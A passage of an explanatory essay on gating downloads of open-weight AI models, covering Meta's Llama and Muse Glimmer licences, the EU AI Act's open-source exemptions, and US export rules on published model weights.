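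Meta doesn't need a gate to find companies above this limit, because there are only a handful and it knows who they are. A record that a company accepted the terms would help Meta mainly in a lawsuit, since the company couldn't easily claim it had never seen the clause. The company might still argue that the engineer who clicked had no authority to accept terms on its behalf.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also withholds the rights to the company's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released that April, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. The exclusion doesn't apply to people who use a finished product built on them, so someone in Berlin may chat with an American company's Llama 4 assistant but has no licence to run the weights.

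A gate can apply this rule only roughly, because Hugging Face's optional EU block checks where the internet connection is located, while Meta's terms depend on where a person lives or where a company has its headquarters.

| User | Hugging Face's EU block | Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin resident at home | Blocked | No licence |
| Berlin resident visiting New York | Allowed | No licence |
| American company's staff in Paris | Blocked | Licensed |
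| French company's staff in Boston | Allowed | No licence |

Asking for each user's home country and employer would correct the mistakes, provided people answered truthfully.

### Does a gate cost a model the EU's open-source exemptions?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 and UNI don't generate any of these, so they probably fall outside the rules.

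According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- write documentation for companies that build on the model;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Providers that qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. None of the exemptions applies to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Gating therefore makes a difference mainly for models above the threshold for general-purpose AI but below the one for systemic risk.

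To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence, publicly available weights and documentation, and a developer that doesn't make money from access to it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone interested must be able to get the model without payment or other restrictions, but "reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification processes" are allowed as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Judging by that passage alone, many gates would be acceptable.

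The passage on monetisation is much stricter. The Commission treats requiring personal data for access to a model like charging for it, unless the data are used strictly for the model's security and bring the developer no commercial or financial gain. Hugging Face's standard gate gives the developer every applicant's username and email address. A developer that uses them to find customers clearly doesn't qualify for this exception, and one that uses them only to record who accepted the licence probably doesn't either.

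| Gate or licence term | Are the exemptions available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User verification, with data used only for security | Probably | The Commission allows this |
| Email addresses collected to find customers | No | Commercial gain |
| Email addresses collected to record acceptance | Probably not | Keeping licence records isn't a security measure |
| Rejection based on country of origin | Probably not | Unfair discrimination |
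| Research use only | No | The licence isn't free and open-source |
| Separate licence above a certain number of users | No | The licence isn't free and open-source |

The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the guidelines, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), also counts requiring user data in exchange for access as monetisation. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) likewise lists collecting user data as a condition of access among the practices that aren't allowed. Developers who want the exemptions therefore have to be careful with Hugging Face's gating feature.

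Llama's licence terms keep it from being exempt, with or without a gate. Hugging Face lists Llama 3-8B as not exempt because its licence isn't free and open-source, and Llama 4's user threshold would disqualify it even if Meta removed every access form.

Apertus is a harder case. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and its use policy might pass because the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But the project also collects email addresses to record agreement and send updates. Collecting them to send security fixes would fit the exception for security, but collecting them to record agreement or to send updates that remove someone's personal data from the model probably wouldn't.

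If the Commission took that view and the AI Act's other conditions applied, the Swiss project would have to write the extra documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. It might avoid this by offering an ungated copy as well, since nobody would then have to provide personal data to get the model. The guidelines don't cover this case.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

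#### Excluding Europe, mirrors and leaks

A developer can also try to avoid the EU's rules by keeping its model out of Europe. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company can take on the model developer's duties. The European Commission accepts this transfer only if the original developer has clearly excluded both distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. Meta's exclusion for Llama 4 seems too narrow to meet that condition, because it lets Europeans use products that contain the models.

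Mirroring a model doesn't usually shift the provider's duties to the person who uploads the copy either. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission takes to mean that it uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Quantising a model uses far less.

Developers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents, and the European Commission counts the exfiltration of weights as one. This requirement clearly covers someone breaking into the developer's servers and stealing the weights. It is less clear whether it covers an approved user posting a gated file, because the Commission's guidelines describe exfiltration as a cybersecurity breach.

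### Are gated weights "published" under US export rules?

US export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as material "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and public websites.

The definition depends on who can get the weights and whether they may pass them on. Apertus probably meets both conditions, since anyone with an account can get the model and Apache 2.0 lets them repost it. The example of subscriptions supports this reading, because subscribers also have to sign up. However, the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a short guide for its researchers, describes a public website as one "with no access controls". Taken literally, this would exclude even a site with a login page, but the phrase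 doesn't appear in the definition.

AlphaFold 3 fails on both counts, because Google DeepMind accepts only certain organisations and forbids them to share the weights with outsiders. Removing the form wouldn't make the weights published while that ban remained. Llama is in between, because Meta lets people redistribute it if they include the licence and follow the use policy. The definition doesn't specify whether such conditions count as restrictions, or whether a leak would make weights published.

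Exporting unpublished weights can be legal, but the developer has to check whether it needs a government licence. That depends on the model, the destination and the recipient. The developer doesn't need a licence for most software and most countries, but it might need one to export to an organisation on the US Entity List, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology.

Manual approval can therefore create some of the compliance work it helps with. A developer that chooses who receives its weights may bring them under the export rules, and it then needs to know each applicant's country and employer to comply. A developer that posts the same file for everyone, with no limits on sharing, may avoid those rules altogether, though US sanctions could still apply.

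#### The January 2025 controls on weights

For a short time, the distinction between published and unpublished weights looked much more important. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. The government would normally have approved exports to a group of allied countries and refused them elsewhere.

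The control didn't cover published weights. A developer could have needed government permission to share a very large model with 50 vetted researchers abroad, but not to publish the weights for anyone to download. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the bureau's judgement that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". That is a reasonable argument for exempting published weights, but not for applying tighter rules to a carefully restricted release.

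The government never put the control into practice. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the department's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it. But that instruction didn't repeal the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

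The bureau had said that it intended to rescind parts of the 2025 changes, and on 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule for White House review. It withdrew that rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). More than a year after introducing the control on weights, the government had neither enforced it nor completed the planned repeal.

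### Muse Glimmer and the move to permissive licences

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The license has none of Llama's special terms on company size, and Europeans can use the model even though it handles images.

The download also appears to be ungated. The instructions in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for quantised copies, don't include an access form or token. Hugging Face's sample code for the full-precision version doesn't include a token either, and a program needs one to download gated weights. Meta supplies its own quantised copies, the smallest of which is 16.8 GB, so users have less need for copies made by others.

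Without a gate or a user threshold, Muse Glimmer looks like a good candidate for the EU's exemptions. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. The Commission doesn't count the computing that went into the larger model, so Muse Glimmer is less likely to cross the threshold for systemic risk.

Meta relied on its own risk assessment, which rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It inferred the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark. On three of the biology and chemistry tests Meta reported, Muse Glimmer scored below Google's Gemma4-31B, a model of similar size. If those ratings are right, requiring a form before download would have prevented little additional harm.

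Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Publishing a stronger model without a gate would be a bigger departure from Llama.

Other popular models already had permissive licences. In the January 2026 survey of 500 models by Chae and colleagues, 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63 models). Another 17.8% had custom licences that included a use policy, such as Llama's. Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy. About 15% had no explicit licence.

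These figures describe licences on one day, so they can't show whether permissive licences are becoming more common. They also don't measure gating, since a developer can put an Apache 2.0 model behind a form, as with Apertus. But most of the popular models had licences that take effect without anyone accepting them, so their developers have less reason to gate them.

### Is gating now mainly a licensing tool?

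Llama's download form mostly serves to get users to accept the licence. Meta lets people repost the weights and has done little screening since 2023, but it needs users to accept a long list of terms. When Meta switched to a licence without those terms, it apparently dropped the form as well. If Meta had considered the form an important safeguard against misuse, it would have had more reason to keep it for a newer, more capable model.

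That explanation doesn't fit every gate. Google DeepMind and Mahmood Lab use theirs to choose who gets AlphaFold 3 and UNI, and Meta itself has rejected people who asked for SAM 3. Meta may also have removed the form for Muse Glimmer to avoid losing users over a delay when Chinese developers offered strong models without a form.

The main argument for a gate like Llama's is that it still makes clear which uses the developer rejects. Meta bans using Llama 4 for weapons, fraud, military work and operating critical infrastructure, among many other things. It also bans removing the model's safety measures and gives an email address for reporting violations. A company's lawyers may take such a list seriously even if nobody has enforced it in court. When Chinese military researchers used Llama, Meta could point to a ban it had already published.

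But nearly all of that value comes from the policy, which Meta could publish without a gate. The gate only makes users click past the policy. The policy is also an imperfect guide to what Meta objects to, because in November 2024 the company allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama but kept its general ban on military use.

A developer that wants users to see its policy could require a click without asking who they are. It would have no list of names, but it could still show that nobody could download the file from its page without accepting the terms. This would also avoid the EU's problem with collecting personal data. Hugging Face's standard gate can't be used this way because it always shares users' contact details.
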